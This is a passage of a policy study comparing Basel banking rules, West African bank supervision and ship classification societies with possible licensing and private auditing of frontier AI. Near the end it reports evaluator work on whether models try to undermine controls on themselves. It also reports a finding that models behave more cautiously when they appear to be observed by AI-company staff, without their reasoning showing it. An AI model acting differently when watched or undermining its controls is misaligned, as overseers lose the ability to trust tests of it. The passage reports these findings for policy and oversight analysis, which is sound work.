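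Take a bank with $7 million of capital that has lent $100 million to 200 companies, $500,000 to each. None of the companies has a credit rating. Under the simple method, an ordinary loan to an unrated company has a risk weight of 100%:

*$7 million ÷ ($100 million × 100%) = 7%*

The bank is below the 8% minimum, so it must raise capital or lend less. An official can check the figure without statistics, but needs honest accounts and some inspection to confirm that the loans exist, that they are in the right category, and that the bank has admitted which ones have gone bad.

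Now suppose that the supervisor lets the bank use its own model, under the simpler of Basel II's two model-based methods for loans. The bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and the rules or the supervisor supply the other numbers. If the bank puts the default rate at 0.5% a year, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A formula converts the average default rate into the rate for an extremely bad year, one in a thousand. The result is 9.8%.
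2. Basel II assumes that the bank loses 45% of each unsecured loan that defaults, so in that year it would lose 4.4% of its lending. Subtracting the 0.2% it loses in an average year leaves 4.2%.
3. An adjustment for the length of the loans, here 2.5 years, raises this to 5.6%.
4. Dividing by the 8% minimum gives a risk weight of 70%, and a general 6% mark-up brings it to 74%.

*$7 million ÷ ($100 million × 74%) = 9.5%*

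The bank now passes with the same capital and loans. But if the true default rate is 1%, the risk weight is 98% and the ratio falls back to about 7%.

Among 200 borrowers, default rates of 0.5% and 1% differ by an average of one default a year. If defaults are independent, a bank with a true rate of 1% would still see no more than one default in about 40% of years. One good year is therefore weak evidence of the lower rate, and the supervisor needs many years of records, preferably including a recession. It also needs someone who can rebuild the estimate and notice if the bank has left out awkward cases. Supervisors often compare a bank's estimates with outside credit ratings, but many developing countries have few rated companies.

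The supervisor is also at a disadvantage because the bank usually has more experts and gains from a low estimate. Jones and Zeitz cite evidence that Basel II cut the capital required of some large banks in the committee's own countries by close to 30%. Basel III later limited the gain with what the Center for Global Development's *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2019) calls the output floor. The total from a bank's models cannot be lower than 72.5% of the total from the standard method. The bank in the example would still pass at the floor, with 9.7%, but the floor limits the damage from a badly wrong model even if nobody finds the error.

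AI regulators face a similar choice. A compute threshold resembles Basel's fixed risk weights because it is crude but a few officials can apply it. A company's own argument that its model is safe may fit the risk much better, but the state needs someone who can find any flaws in it. A state with few experts could borrow Basel's floor and set conditions, such as a minimum standard of security, that companies must meet whatever their safety arguments.

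### Wide but shallow adoption

Jones and Zeitz used surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, which trains and advises bank supervisors, to measure how far regulators had adopted Basel II and III. They divided the two agreements into 18 components and counted a component as adopted if the country had published a final rule for it. Their data cover 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee.

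| Position in 2015 | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Components counted | 10 | 8 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one | 71 | 41 |
| Jurisdictions with none | 29 | 59 |
| Average number adopted | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Jurisdictions that adopted most | 15 had eight or more | 5 had six or more |

Of 100 jurisdictions, 71 were implementing Basel II, but 18 of those 71 had adopted only one or two of its ten parts.

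The regulators were also selective about which rules they adopted. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks use their own models for any type of risk, and the number had not risen since 2010. All of these except Bahrain and Peru had also adopted the part of Basel II that strengthens supervision, which several experts consider a precondition for using models. Much of the shallow adoption therefore looks like good judgement, since regulators mostly left out the parts they would have struggled to check. Regulators could not make the same choice under an AI treaty with common minimum criteria.

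Implementation was probably weaker than the table suggests. The surveys were voluntary, so regulators that had done little may have been less likely to reply. Spot checks of national laws mostly confirmed the answers, but a published rule is not proof of enforcement, and Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about enforcement. Tabart's *Basel Implementation in Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries* identifies 11 poorer countries that had begun to adopt Basel III early and studies four of them, from Bangladesh, which had adopted it fully, to Sri Lanka, which had adopted very little. It also examines only the rules these countries enacted, not how they applied them.

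Supervisors from developing countries told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, that their biggest obstacle was a shortage of highly skilled staff. The cost to banks does not seem to explain the gaps. Banks in many developing countries already held more capital than the Basel minimum, because their governments required it or because business there was risky. More than a third of Africa's national regulators set higher minimums than Basel II and III.

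In Jones and Zeitz's tests, countries with larger financial sectors adopted more of the Basel rules. An extra 39% of GDP in private credit was associated with about two more components of Basel II. Countries with better general ratings for regulation also adopted more of Basel II, but not of Basel III. The number of supervisors per bank made no visible difference, perhaps because the figures are poor. China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand seven. With so few countries and so much missing data, the tests cannot prove causes, and Jones and Zeitz present them only as initial support for their explanations.

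### Why regulators adopted rules that fitted badly

Many of the new rules address risks that barely exist in poorer countries. Basel III has detailed requirements for derivatives, for example, but banks in a low-income country are more likely to fail because the price of the country's main export collapses or because they have lent too much to one company.

Reputation is one reason developing countries adopt Basel rules despite their drawbacks. Foreign investors can't easily judge an unfamiliar central bank, but they have heard of Basel III. A senior official of India's central bank said in 2015 that any departure from global standards would hurt Indian banks' reputation and put them at a disadvantage abroad. A government that wants its country to become a regional financial centre has even more reason to advertise strict rules. A state that wanted foreign data centres might adopt AI licensing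 criteria for the same purpose, and then find it hard to refuse licences to the companies it had hoped to attract.

Banks that want to expand abroad often need their home regulator to adopt the Basel standards. Under the Basel framework, the host country reviews how well a foreign bank's home country supervises it. If the host finds the supervision inadequate, it makes the bank set up a separate local company, which costs more to run than a branch. Jones and Zeitz found that countries with at least one bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II by 2008, and 0.76 more of Basel III by 2015, than otherwise similar countries without one. The share of foreign banks in a country's own market had no clear effect, although these banks have a motive to lobby for rules that they already meet at home and that local competitors would find expensive.

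Regulators also have a reason to adopt Basel II if neighbouring countries have, because shared rules make it easier to supervise banks that operate across borders. Copying the accepted standard protects officials from blame if a bank later fails. Finally, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly encouraged countries to adopt international standards, particularly Basel I and the Core Principles.

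### Angola's paper rules and Ethiopia's refusal

Emily Jones also led a comparative project at Oxford on eleven developing countries and regions. According to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, only three of them (Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria) had implemented any part of Basel II or III when the project began in 2015. By January 2019, ten had. In the 2015 survey, 19 of the 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries had not implemented any part of either standard.

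The project's book, *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), describes three broad responses. Some governments adopted the standards and made a serious effort to apply them. In Pakistan, politicians, regulators and banks all supported the standards, while in Ghana reform-minded politicians were the main force behind them. Other governments adopted the rules without enforcing them, which the book calls mock compliance. A few avoided the standards and regulated banks by their own rules.

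Angola is the book's clearest case of compliance on paper. Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira called their chapter on it "For the English to See", after a Portuguese expression for things done for show. From 2009, Angola passed many new banking rules, partly because its banks needed foreign banks to keep doing business with them. But the banks had close ties to the political elite, and officials enforced the rules weakly. Better-trained inspectors would not have solved this, because the government had reasons not to act on what they found. For AI, a treaty body could look for the same pattern by asking when a state last refused or suspended a licence, and what happened to the official who did it.

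Ethiopia was the only one of the eleven countries without any component of Basel II or III in January 2019. In the book, Toni Weis explains this largely as a choice. The government wanted banks to finance its development plans and kept foreign banks out, so it had little reason to adopt standards that would impress foreign investors. Jones and Zeitz, citing earlier research, point instead to the authorities' lack of staff and money. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate, because a regulator that sees no benefit in a rule will not hire people to apply it. In December 2024 Ethiopia's parliament voted to admit foreign banks, which gives its central bank a stronger reason to adopt international rules.

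Ethiopia could openly stay with Basel I because it had not committed to any other standard. A member of an AI treaty would not have that option. If the treaty's criteria were too hard for it to meet, it would have to leave, ask for an exemption or pretend to comply, and pretending would probably be the easiest.

### Core Principles first, or lighter rules

In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, the World Bank and the IMF advised countries with weak supervisors and few international banking links to focus on the Core Principles. They could adopt the more advanced capital rules later, "at a pace tailored to their circumstances" (quoted in the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Policy implications*). This order makes sense because extra rules do little to help a supervisor who has no power to inspect a bank or who can be fired for offending a minister.

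The advice has some weaknesses, however. The Global Economic Governance Programme notes that there is surprisingly little evidence that complying with the Core Principles makes banks safer. The principles are also hard to meet, because supervisors depend on politicians for their independence and their power to punish banks. The Basel Committee made them harder to meet in April 2024. It kept the number of principles at 29 but gave supervisors more to check on climate-related risks, digital finance and banks' ability to keep working through disruptions such as cyberattacks. A country could therefore spend years catching up with the basic standard.

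Investors may also ignore the recommended order. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, convened a task force that included current and former central bankers from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The task force suggested making the Core Principles, instead of Basel III, the main sign of a good regulator. The World Bank or IMF would assess each country regularly. When the task force reported in 2019, many small countries had no regular assessment, and a government could block publication of the results.

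The task force's other main recommendation was proportionality, which means scaling a rule's demands to the size and risk of what is regulated. It proposed that supervisors concentrate on the largest dangers, usually bad loans and a shortage of cash. Where a risk is hard to model, they could require a fixed amount of extra capital. They could also limit lending to a single industry or in foreign currency. These limits are cruder than Basel III but address the problems their banks have. The task force also recommended that regulators compare the costs and benefits of changes before making them, announce them early and phase them in slowly.

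The task force also warned against taking proportionality too far. If every country adapts the rules in its own way, no common standard remains and countries become hard to compare. The task force recommended that neighbouring countries with similar banks agree on one simplified set of rules, which would also spare each of them from writing its own.

The Oxford programme gives national regulators more freedom, advising them to rewrite the standards for local conditions instead of copying them. But a regulator needs considerable expertise to know which parts it can safely leave out, and the countries that would gain most from simpler rules are the least able to write them. The programme recognises this and wants the Basel Committee to build proportionality into the standards from the start and say plainly when a country need not adopt a component. This division of labour also seems better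 for AI, since the states that write the licensing criteria will have most of the experts.

Proportionality would have to work differently for AI, though. A small bank in a poor country mostly endangers its own depositors, so lighter rules put few outsiders at risk. A frontier model trained in a poor country could be as dangerous to the rest of the world as one trained in California. The criteria could reasonably be lighter for small data centres or modest training runs, but not for large ones just because the host country has few inspectors. The treaty could instead vary who applies the criteria.

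### A single Banking Commission for eight states

A single Banking Commission supervises banks across the West African Monetary Union, whose members (Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger, Senegal and Togo) share a currency and a central bank, the BCEAO. The Commission is closer to the Eastern Caribbean's joint aviation authority than to the Pacific's hired inspectors, because it can give orders and impose penalties itself.

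The IMF's *Detailed Assessment Report on the Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2022), which IMF and World Bank assessors prepared after a remote visit in September 2021, describes the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand any document, inspect banks and their foreign operations, remove managers, withdraw licences and order banks to raise capital. Finance ministers formally grant the licences, but they must follow the Commission's opinion, and if a minister does nothing for 30 days, the opinion takes effect. A government that disagrees may appeal to the union's Council of Ministers, but none had done so by 2021.

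The Commission Bancaire de l'UMOA does refuse applicants. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* shows that it approved two new banking licences that year and rejected two. Banks licensed in one member state can also apply to open branches in another, and the Commission rejected 14 of 15 such requests between 2023 and 2025. If a joint AI regulator never refused an applicant, that would be some reason to distrust it.

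The Commission also has a secure income, unlike most of the shared aviation bodies. The central bank pays all of its costs and provides its staff, so governments and banks can't weaken the Commission by paying late. This would be hard to copy for AI, because few regional bodies have their own income as a central bank does. A union with a central bank could perhaps ask it to pay for a small AI unit, but the bank might reasonably object that this is not its job.

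### Two agreements at once

In the 2015 survey, the union was one of ten jurisdictions that reported no steps towards Basel II. On 1 January 2018, a single set of rules introduced much of Basel II and III for banks in all eight of its countries. In the Oxford project's book, Ousseni Illy and Seydou Ouedraogo attribute the change to the union's central bankers, who were under pressure from the IMF.

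One team of drafters could therefore do work that would otherwise have needed eight. The central bank can issue many technical rules, but each national parliament still has to pass the main banking law, and the assessors found that this caused long delays. They also found that some of the new rules were a shock to banks without the necessary experts or computer systems, and that small banks were falling behind large ones in applying them. The Commission could legally set different standards for different banks, but had done so only for the most important banks.

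The assessors rated the union against all 29 of the Core Principles, in the version that applied before the 2024 revision.

| Rating | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 | Permitted activities, operational risk |
| Largely compliant | 14 | Licensing, capital rules, liquidity |
| Materially non-compliant | 10 | Independence and resources, bad loans, large exposures, disclosure |
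| Non-compliant | 3 | Approval of acquisitions, corrective action and penalties, money laundering |

The capital rules got a good rating, but enforcement got the worst rating. About 20 institutions, most of them state-owned, had less capital than the minimum, and the assessors recommended closing those that had none left. In such cases the Commission had almost always issued a reprimand, and had sometimes put off its decision from one meeting to the next. Aviation authorities also score lowest for getting problems corrected.

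Some of the new rules were not enforced. Banks have had to publish information about their risks since the union adopted its disclosure rules in 2016. Five years later, the union had still not issued the detailed instructions, nobody checked what the banks published, and some banks did not even have a website. At the end of 2020, only 27 institutions met the planned concentration limit, which caps lending to a single borrower at 25% of a bank's capital. The limit was not yet fully in force, and in economies with few large companies it is hard for a bank to spread its loans.

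The average capital ratio has since risen, from 12.4% at the end of 2020 to 15.6% at the end of 2025, against a minimum of 11.5%. *Key Banking System Risks in the WAEMU* (Ayvazyan, 2024), an IMF paper, credits the new rules and better supervision with helping the region's banks through recent shocks.

But Ayvazyan also found that the banks' exposure to their own governments had grown substantially. By the IMF's figures, it averaged 31% of their assets at the end of 2020, almost three times the 2004 level. Most developing countries give government bonds in local currency a risk weight of zero, according to the Center for Global Development. If the bank in the earlier example moved $31 million from company loans into such bonds, its capital ratio would rise from 7% to 10.1%, even though governments can default. A simple rule is easier to check than a model, but it can miss a large risk. The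 assessors recommended that West African banks hold extra capital against this risk.

### Staff, penalties and the states' votes

The number of firms that the Commission Bancaire de l'UMOA supervises has grown faster than its staff. In 2007 it had 39 supervisors for 112 firms. By 2020 it had 74 for 384, as it had taken on large microfinance lenders and mobile-money companies. The desk team that analyses the firms' reports still had 17 people, as in 2007, and had to collect much of the data by hand. At the end of 2025 the Commission had 92 supervisory staff for 493 firms.

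Keeping staff was less of a problem. Only eight employees had resigned in five years, one of them for a bank. Staff have to wait two years before joining any firm the Commission supervises. The assessors thought this too strict and suggested applying it only to firms the employee had recently supervised. An AI regulator would find such a rule much harder to impose, because good engineers have many other offers.

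Enforcement has become tougher since the assessment. In 2025 the Commission carried out 82 inspections and issued 40 formal orders, twice as many as the year before. It also gave 30 reprimands and six warnings, and all but one came with a fine. The assessors had criticised it for never publishing its penalties, which it has since begun to do. The WAMU Banking Commission's *Publication of disciplinary and pecuniary sanctions issued by the Supervisory Board* reports a reprimand from December 2025 for a bank in Côte d'Ivoire with weak controls against money laundering. These figures don't show whether the banks corrected the problems, but they suggest that an outside assessment can change how a regulator behaves.

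The fines may still be too small. At the time of the assessment, the maximum fine for a bank was 300 million CFA francs (about €457,000), which the assessors considered no real deterrent for the largest groups. AI companies are far richer, so fines capped at a fixed amount would deter them even less. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by tying its maximum fine to the developer's turnover.

The Commission also works with supervisors elsewhere, since 32 banking groups own most of the region's banks and several are headquartered in other countries. In 2025 it carried out two joint inspections with Morocco's central bank, the home supervisor of three large groups. A host state could similarly inspect an AI data centre with experts from the developer's home state. Its officials would see the evidence for themselves and learn from people who do this work regularly.

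The main dispute is about the member states' influence. Eight of the 17 votes on the board that supervises banks belong to officials of the national governments, some of which own the banks in trouble. The assessors saw a substantial risk of political interference and proposed that these officials attend without voting. The union's authorities refused, saying that the states had handed over their banking supervision and needed a role in it, and that this shared responsibility was why governments supported the Commission's decisions.

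The authorities have a point, because governments might never have created the Commission without those seats. The rules on appeals are harder to defend. A bank can challenge a penalty before the Council of Ministers, which decides unanimously, so one country's minister can cancel the penalty. By 2021 the Council had upheld the penalties that came before it, but the possibility of cancellation might still discourage the Commission from punishing a bank with a powerful owner. The assessors recommended that appeals go only to the union's court. A shared AI regulator would need the same protection, particularly if it had to punish a company that was a member country's largest investor.

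## Private inspectors: ship classification societies and AI auditors

The West African Banking Commission employs its own inspectors, but a state can regulate shipping with almost none. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people, yet more than 4,000 merchant ships fly its flag, and only Liberia and Panama have larger fleets by tonnage. As the flag state, the Marshall Islands must ensure that these ships follow the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Private firms do nearly all of this work. International Registries, a company in Virginia, runs the register, and classification societies inspect the ships and sign certificates in the government's name.

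Classification societies are older than the treaties. The first began in eighteenth-century London, where insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. A society writes technical rules for hulls and engines and checks ships against them for owners, who usually can't get insurance or a loan without its approval. Because the societies already had surveyors in ports around the world, governments found it convenient to have them do official inspections too.

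### Agreement, survey and certificate

A flag state signs a written agreement with a classification society, which then becomes a "recognized organization". The agreement lists the inspections the society may carry out and the certificates it may issue. It also lets the society demand repairs and specifies what the society must report to the government. Some states keep certain decisions for themselves, such as whether to exempt a ship from a rule.

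The society's surveyor then examines the ship. Most safety certificates for cargo ships last five years, with a smaller survey every year and a thorough one before renewal. On an old tanker, the thorough survey includes measuring the steel with ultrasound, because corrosion can thin the plates inside a tank. The owner has to replace any plate that has lost too much thickness. When the ship passes, the society issues the certificate, and foreign ports normally accept it.

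The main safety treaty, SOLAS, requires the flag state to "fully guarantee" these surveys, so the state remains responsible for them, as in aviation. Under an IMO code that became binding in 2015, the state must check that the society has enough resources, keep the right to inspect ships itself, and have staff who know the rules well enough to supervise.

A fleet of thousands of ships makes supervision easier because a small state team can learn a lot about a society by checking a sample of its surveys. If a society does 5% of its surveys badly and the flag state repeats 200 of them at random, the state should find about ten bad ones. The chance of finding none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000.

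IMO audits flag states, normally every seven years, and these audits have been compulsory since 2016. Its auditors check, among other things, whether the state has proper agreements with its classification societies and monitors their work. IMO does not publish a score for each state as ICAO does, so outsiders find it harder to tell which governments supervise their societies well.

### Inspection in foreign ports

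A port state can send its own officers aboard a foreign ship to check its certificates and general condition. If something seems wrong, they examine the ship in more detail, and they can detain it until the owner fixes the problem. Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, notes that shipping, like aviation, had trouble getting states to enforce common rules and turned to regional cooperation. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), the maritime authorities of Canada and most European coastal states share their inspection results. Other regions have similar agreements.

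The Paris MoU uses these results to decide which ships to inspect most often. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. A ship's risk rating depends partly on its age and history and on the records of its flag and classification society. An owner who picks a lax society may therefore save money on repairs but lose time in port to more frequent inspections.

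For the flag lists it published in 2023, the Paris MoU compared three years of detentions with a reference rate of 7%. If *N* is the number of inspections, the limits were:

*0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))*

Flags below the lower limit went on the white list and flags above the upper limit on the black list. The rest were grey.

| Inspections in three years | White list | Black list |
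|---|---|---|
| 50 | No detentions | 7 or more |
| 1,000 | 56 or fewer | 84 or more |
| 5,000 | 319 or fewer | 381 or more |

The Marshall Islands and Liberia, whose registers American companies run, were both on the white list. With thousands of inspections each, they needed detention rates below roughly 6.4% to qualify. Panama, which is much richer than Liberia and has a large maritime authority of its own, had slipped to the grey list. Comoros, Togo and Tanzania have all spent years on the black list.

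The Paris MoU rates recognized organizations in a similar way, but it uses a reference rate of 2% and counts only detentions for which the inspectors hold the society responsible. A society might be held responsible for badly corroded steel, for example, because the corrosion was probably there at the last survey, but not for a lifeboat engine that may have failed since. The largest societies, such as DNV, Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, regularly get the top rating and are held responsible for a detention in well under 1% of inspections, though a few small societies do far worse.

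A government with little capacity can still have a good fleet. International Registries has its own inspectors, funded by shipowners' fees. It also has a reason to keep the flag's record clean, since good owners would leave if ports kept detaining their ships. But owners of old, poorly maintained ships tend to choose undemanding flags, so the lists reflect the ships each flag attracts as well as how well it administers them.

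The Marshall Islands' success would be hard to repeat for AI, because thousands of ships share the cost of its register, while a country with one data centre might have only one fee-payer. Ships can also escape strict port inspections by using other ports.

### The *Erika*

The shipowner chooses the classification society and pays for the survey. A surveyor who orders expensive repairs may lose the client to another society, and the flag state has little reason to object to leniency if it is competing with other states for the shipowner's registration fees. Insurers, lenders and port inspectors push for stricter surveys, but they examine the ship less often and less thoroughly than the surveyor does.

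The *Erika* was a 25-year-old tanker under the Maltese flag. In 1998 its owner moved it from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion during an annual survey in Sicily, but postponed a closer examination until January and let the ship sail. On 12 December the ship broke in two off Brittany, spilling about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and polluting about 400 kilometres of coast. French investigators traced the break-up to badly corroded steel.

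The case does not prove that the surveyor went easy on a paying client, since he may have misjudged how quickly the corrosion was weakening the ship. But keeping the ship in port would have cost the owner money, and the owner had already changed classification societies once.

French courts convicted RINA, the ship's owner and manager, and the oil company Total of causing pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA had claimed immunity because it was acting for Malta. The courts did not accept this, so a society that works for a government can still face trial.

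The EU tightened its rules in 2001 and again in 2009. Societies now need EU recognition to work for member states, and the European Maritime Safety Agency, which the EU created after the *Erika* spill, inspects them. The European Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its relevant turnover or withdraw its recognition. Societies must also have an independent body check their quality systems, and they have rules to stop owners from avoiding overdue repairs by switching to another society. Ports gained stronger powers to ban ships with repeated detentions, and governments phased out single-hull tankers like the *Erika* sooner than planned.

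The shipowner still chooses and pays the classification society, but the reforms made it riskier for the society to be lenient. This works only if someone else inspects the ship later.

### Private regulators for AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a comparable system for the United States. A government commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety and security standards. An AI developer could choose one, which would audit the company every year and certify it if it complied. In return, victims could not sue the company for harm caused by customers who misused its models. The company would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private regulator withdrew the certificate.

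Several private regulators could try different methods and specialise, for example in open-weight models. But developers might all choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission found a private regulator negligent and revoked its licence, every company that regulator had certified would lose its protection at once. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that accepted careless ones.

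This power goes further than the Paris MoU, which only sends more inspectors to the clients of a poorly performing society. It may also be too severe to use. If one private regulator certified most of the big AI companies, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, so the commission might tolerate poor work instead. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

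The conflict of interest would probably be worse than in shipping because AI auditors would have so few clients. If a society with 10,000 similar ships loses an owner with 20 of them, it loses 0.2% of its business. An AI auditor with five equal clients would lose 20% if one left. Ball concentrates on the experts, many of whom would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. He suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

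A host state could not copy the whole scheme, because protection from lawsuits, though valuable in the United States, is a weak incentive where such suits are rare. It would have to make the audit compulsory and use the licence as the incentive. It could still use the private regulators, which Ball expects to work across borders more easily than governments do. A small state might recognize two or three that a larger country had already licensed, much as flag states recognize the same few classification societies.

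### Who could do the work now

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose staff would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A month earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models.

The pilot assessments at OpenAI are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, or two person-years of work. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's staff will have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.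 A state would need several such teams for a complete licence assessment, and the existing teams are already busy with the largest companies.

Auditors who work inside the company can see more, just as a ship surveyor sees more by entering the tanks than by looking only at the paint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally, as well as problems with the company's own procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use. Apollo sells this kind of auditing, but the argument is sound.

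The access OpenAI granted is narrower than it had promised, however. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers complained the pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A government should ask for the same right in any contract, because otherwise it could not know what the auditor did not see.

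The auditors also lack a common standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. In shipping, the treaties and the classification society's rules, rather than the shipowner, determine what the surveyor checks. OpenAI's list also gives the company time to fix problems before publication, which can be reasonable if a finding would help hackers.

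Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed two people who doubt that auditors inside a company can stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, but warns that they will befriend the people they are supposed to criticise. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both also object to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let the company remove confidential material from reports. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial interests to influence what it cuts. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful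 oversight.

Chiodo adds that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make a full audit very hard to staff. Politics may further narrow the choice of auditors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk.

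### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

Many more audits may be coming. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

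1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

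The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls, then audits them with a narrow scope and gives a favourable report. The accord doesn't rule this out. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the auditors' quality. Schellman would gain from such rules because it sells accredited AI audits, but the accord does leave this gap. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the accord more broadly for leaving companies free to decide how much oversight they get.

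The accord provides for an auditor, who corresponds to the surveyor in shipping, but it lacks most of the rest of shipping's oversight system. No government authorises the auditor, the report does not lead to a certificate, and nobody audits the government's supervision. A foreign host state could ask to see a report, but the company would have no duty to provide it. The accord could still help host states indirectly, if demand from six large clients encourages more firms to start auditing and train staff.

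### What the state has to keep

To supervise a private auditor, a host state would need to keep at least:

- the decision to grant, refuse or suspend the licence, and the power to dismiss the auditor;
- control over the auditor's appointment and the scope of the audit, with the company paying the state, which then pays the auditor;
- a right to the full report and the evidence behind it, before the company can edit them;
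- money and legal authority to get a second opinion from an unrelated expert;
- a few permanent staff who can understand the reports and question the people who wrote them.

The staff might consist of an engineer who has run model tests, a security specialist, a lawyer and an inspection manager. Four people is a guess, since no state has tried this.

A state that receives few AI assessments could not judge an auditor by rechecking a sample, as it can with a large fleet of ships. If an auditor did 5% of its assessments badly and the state received one a year, the state could recheck every one for five years and still have a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good work. The state's staff would have to review each report closely and probably pay for a second opinion on the most important tests.

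Paying auditors through the state would stop an AI company from punishing a strict auditor by hiring another, as shipowners can do with classification societies. The auditor might still want other business from the company, so the state should also bar it from doing paid work for the company for a few years before and after the audit.

### A port inspection for AI

A second inspection by another government could catch errors that the auditor and the host state missed. The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's supervision of models on its own market. Like a port inspector, the AI Office does not depend on the host state or on an auditor the company chose.

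A model may be dangerous before it reaches any market. A ship has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, but a developer can use a new model internally for months, and thieves could steal it during that time. A port can also hold a ship until the owner repairs it, whereas withdrawing a model from sale in Europe does not remove copies elsewhere.

Unlike a corroded tank, a model can also behave differently depending on who inspects it. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models identical tasks while changing who they appeared to be working for, and their behaviour changed. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, which makes the change harder to spot.

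A treaty would also have to say that a host state's licence does not oblige other members to accept the model. Aviation has a precedent. Ratajczyk describes how France, which followed ICAO's age limit of 60 for pilots, sometimes barred British flights with older pilots from its airspace, although Britain allowed pilots over 60. Importing states could similarly retest a model that a host had licensed and publish the name of the auditor that passed it.

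Such results could eventually help small states decide which auditors to trust, but they would accumulate slowly. The Paris MoU does not rate a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 large models, barely above that minimum, and they would be divided among several auditors.

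## Proposals for an international body that monitors AI firms for states

A state that hires a private auditor has little evidence to help it choose a good one. Several researchers have suggested that an international public body could do some of the auditor's work instead. Nobody has founded such a body yet, and most proposed designs offer little to a state that has no regulator.

### Monitoring as a service

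The plan by Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organization offers the most to states without a technical regulator. They argue that AI can do harm across borders, so a dangerous model trained under a weak regulator threatens people everywhere. Companies and governments also compete, and a careful developer may lose to a careless one in a country with laxer rules. Common minimum standards would remove the advantage of laxer rules, but only if states without a technical regulator could enforce them too.

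Trager and colleagues propose that, at a state's request, an international organization's staff would check whether AI companies in that state's jurisdiction met the standards. The state would impose any penalties. They prefer this to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. They consider such referrals highly politicised and too slow for AI.

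A government that used the service would still have to act promptly on the monitors' findings to count as fully compliant, and another part of the organization would judge whether it did. This assessment would probably cover results as well as laws. It is modeled on the work of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and rates countries on 11 practical outcomes. A state with Angola's record of enforcing banking rules would probably do badly on such a test.

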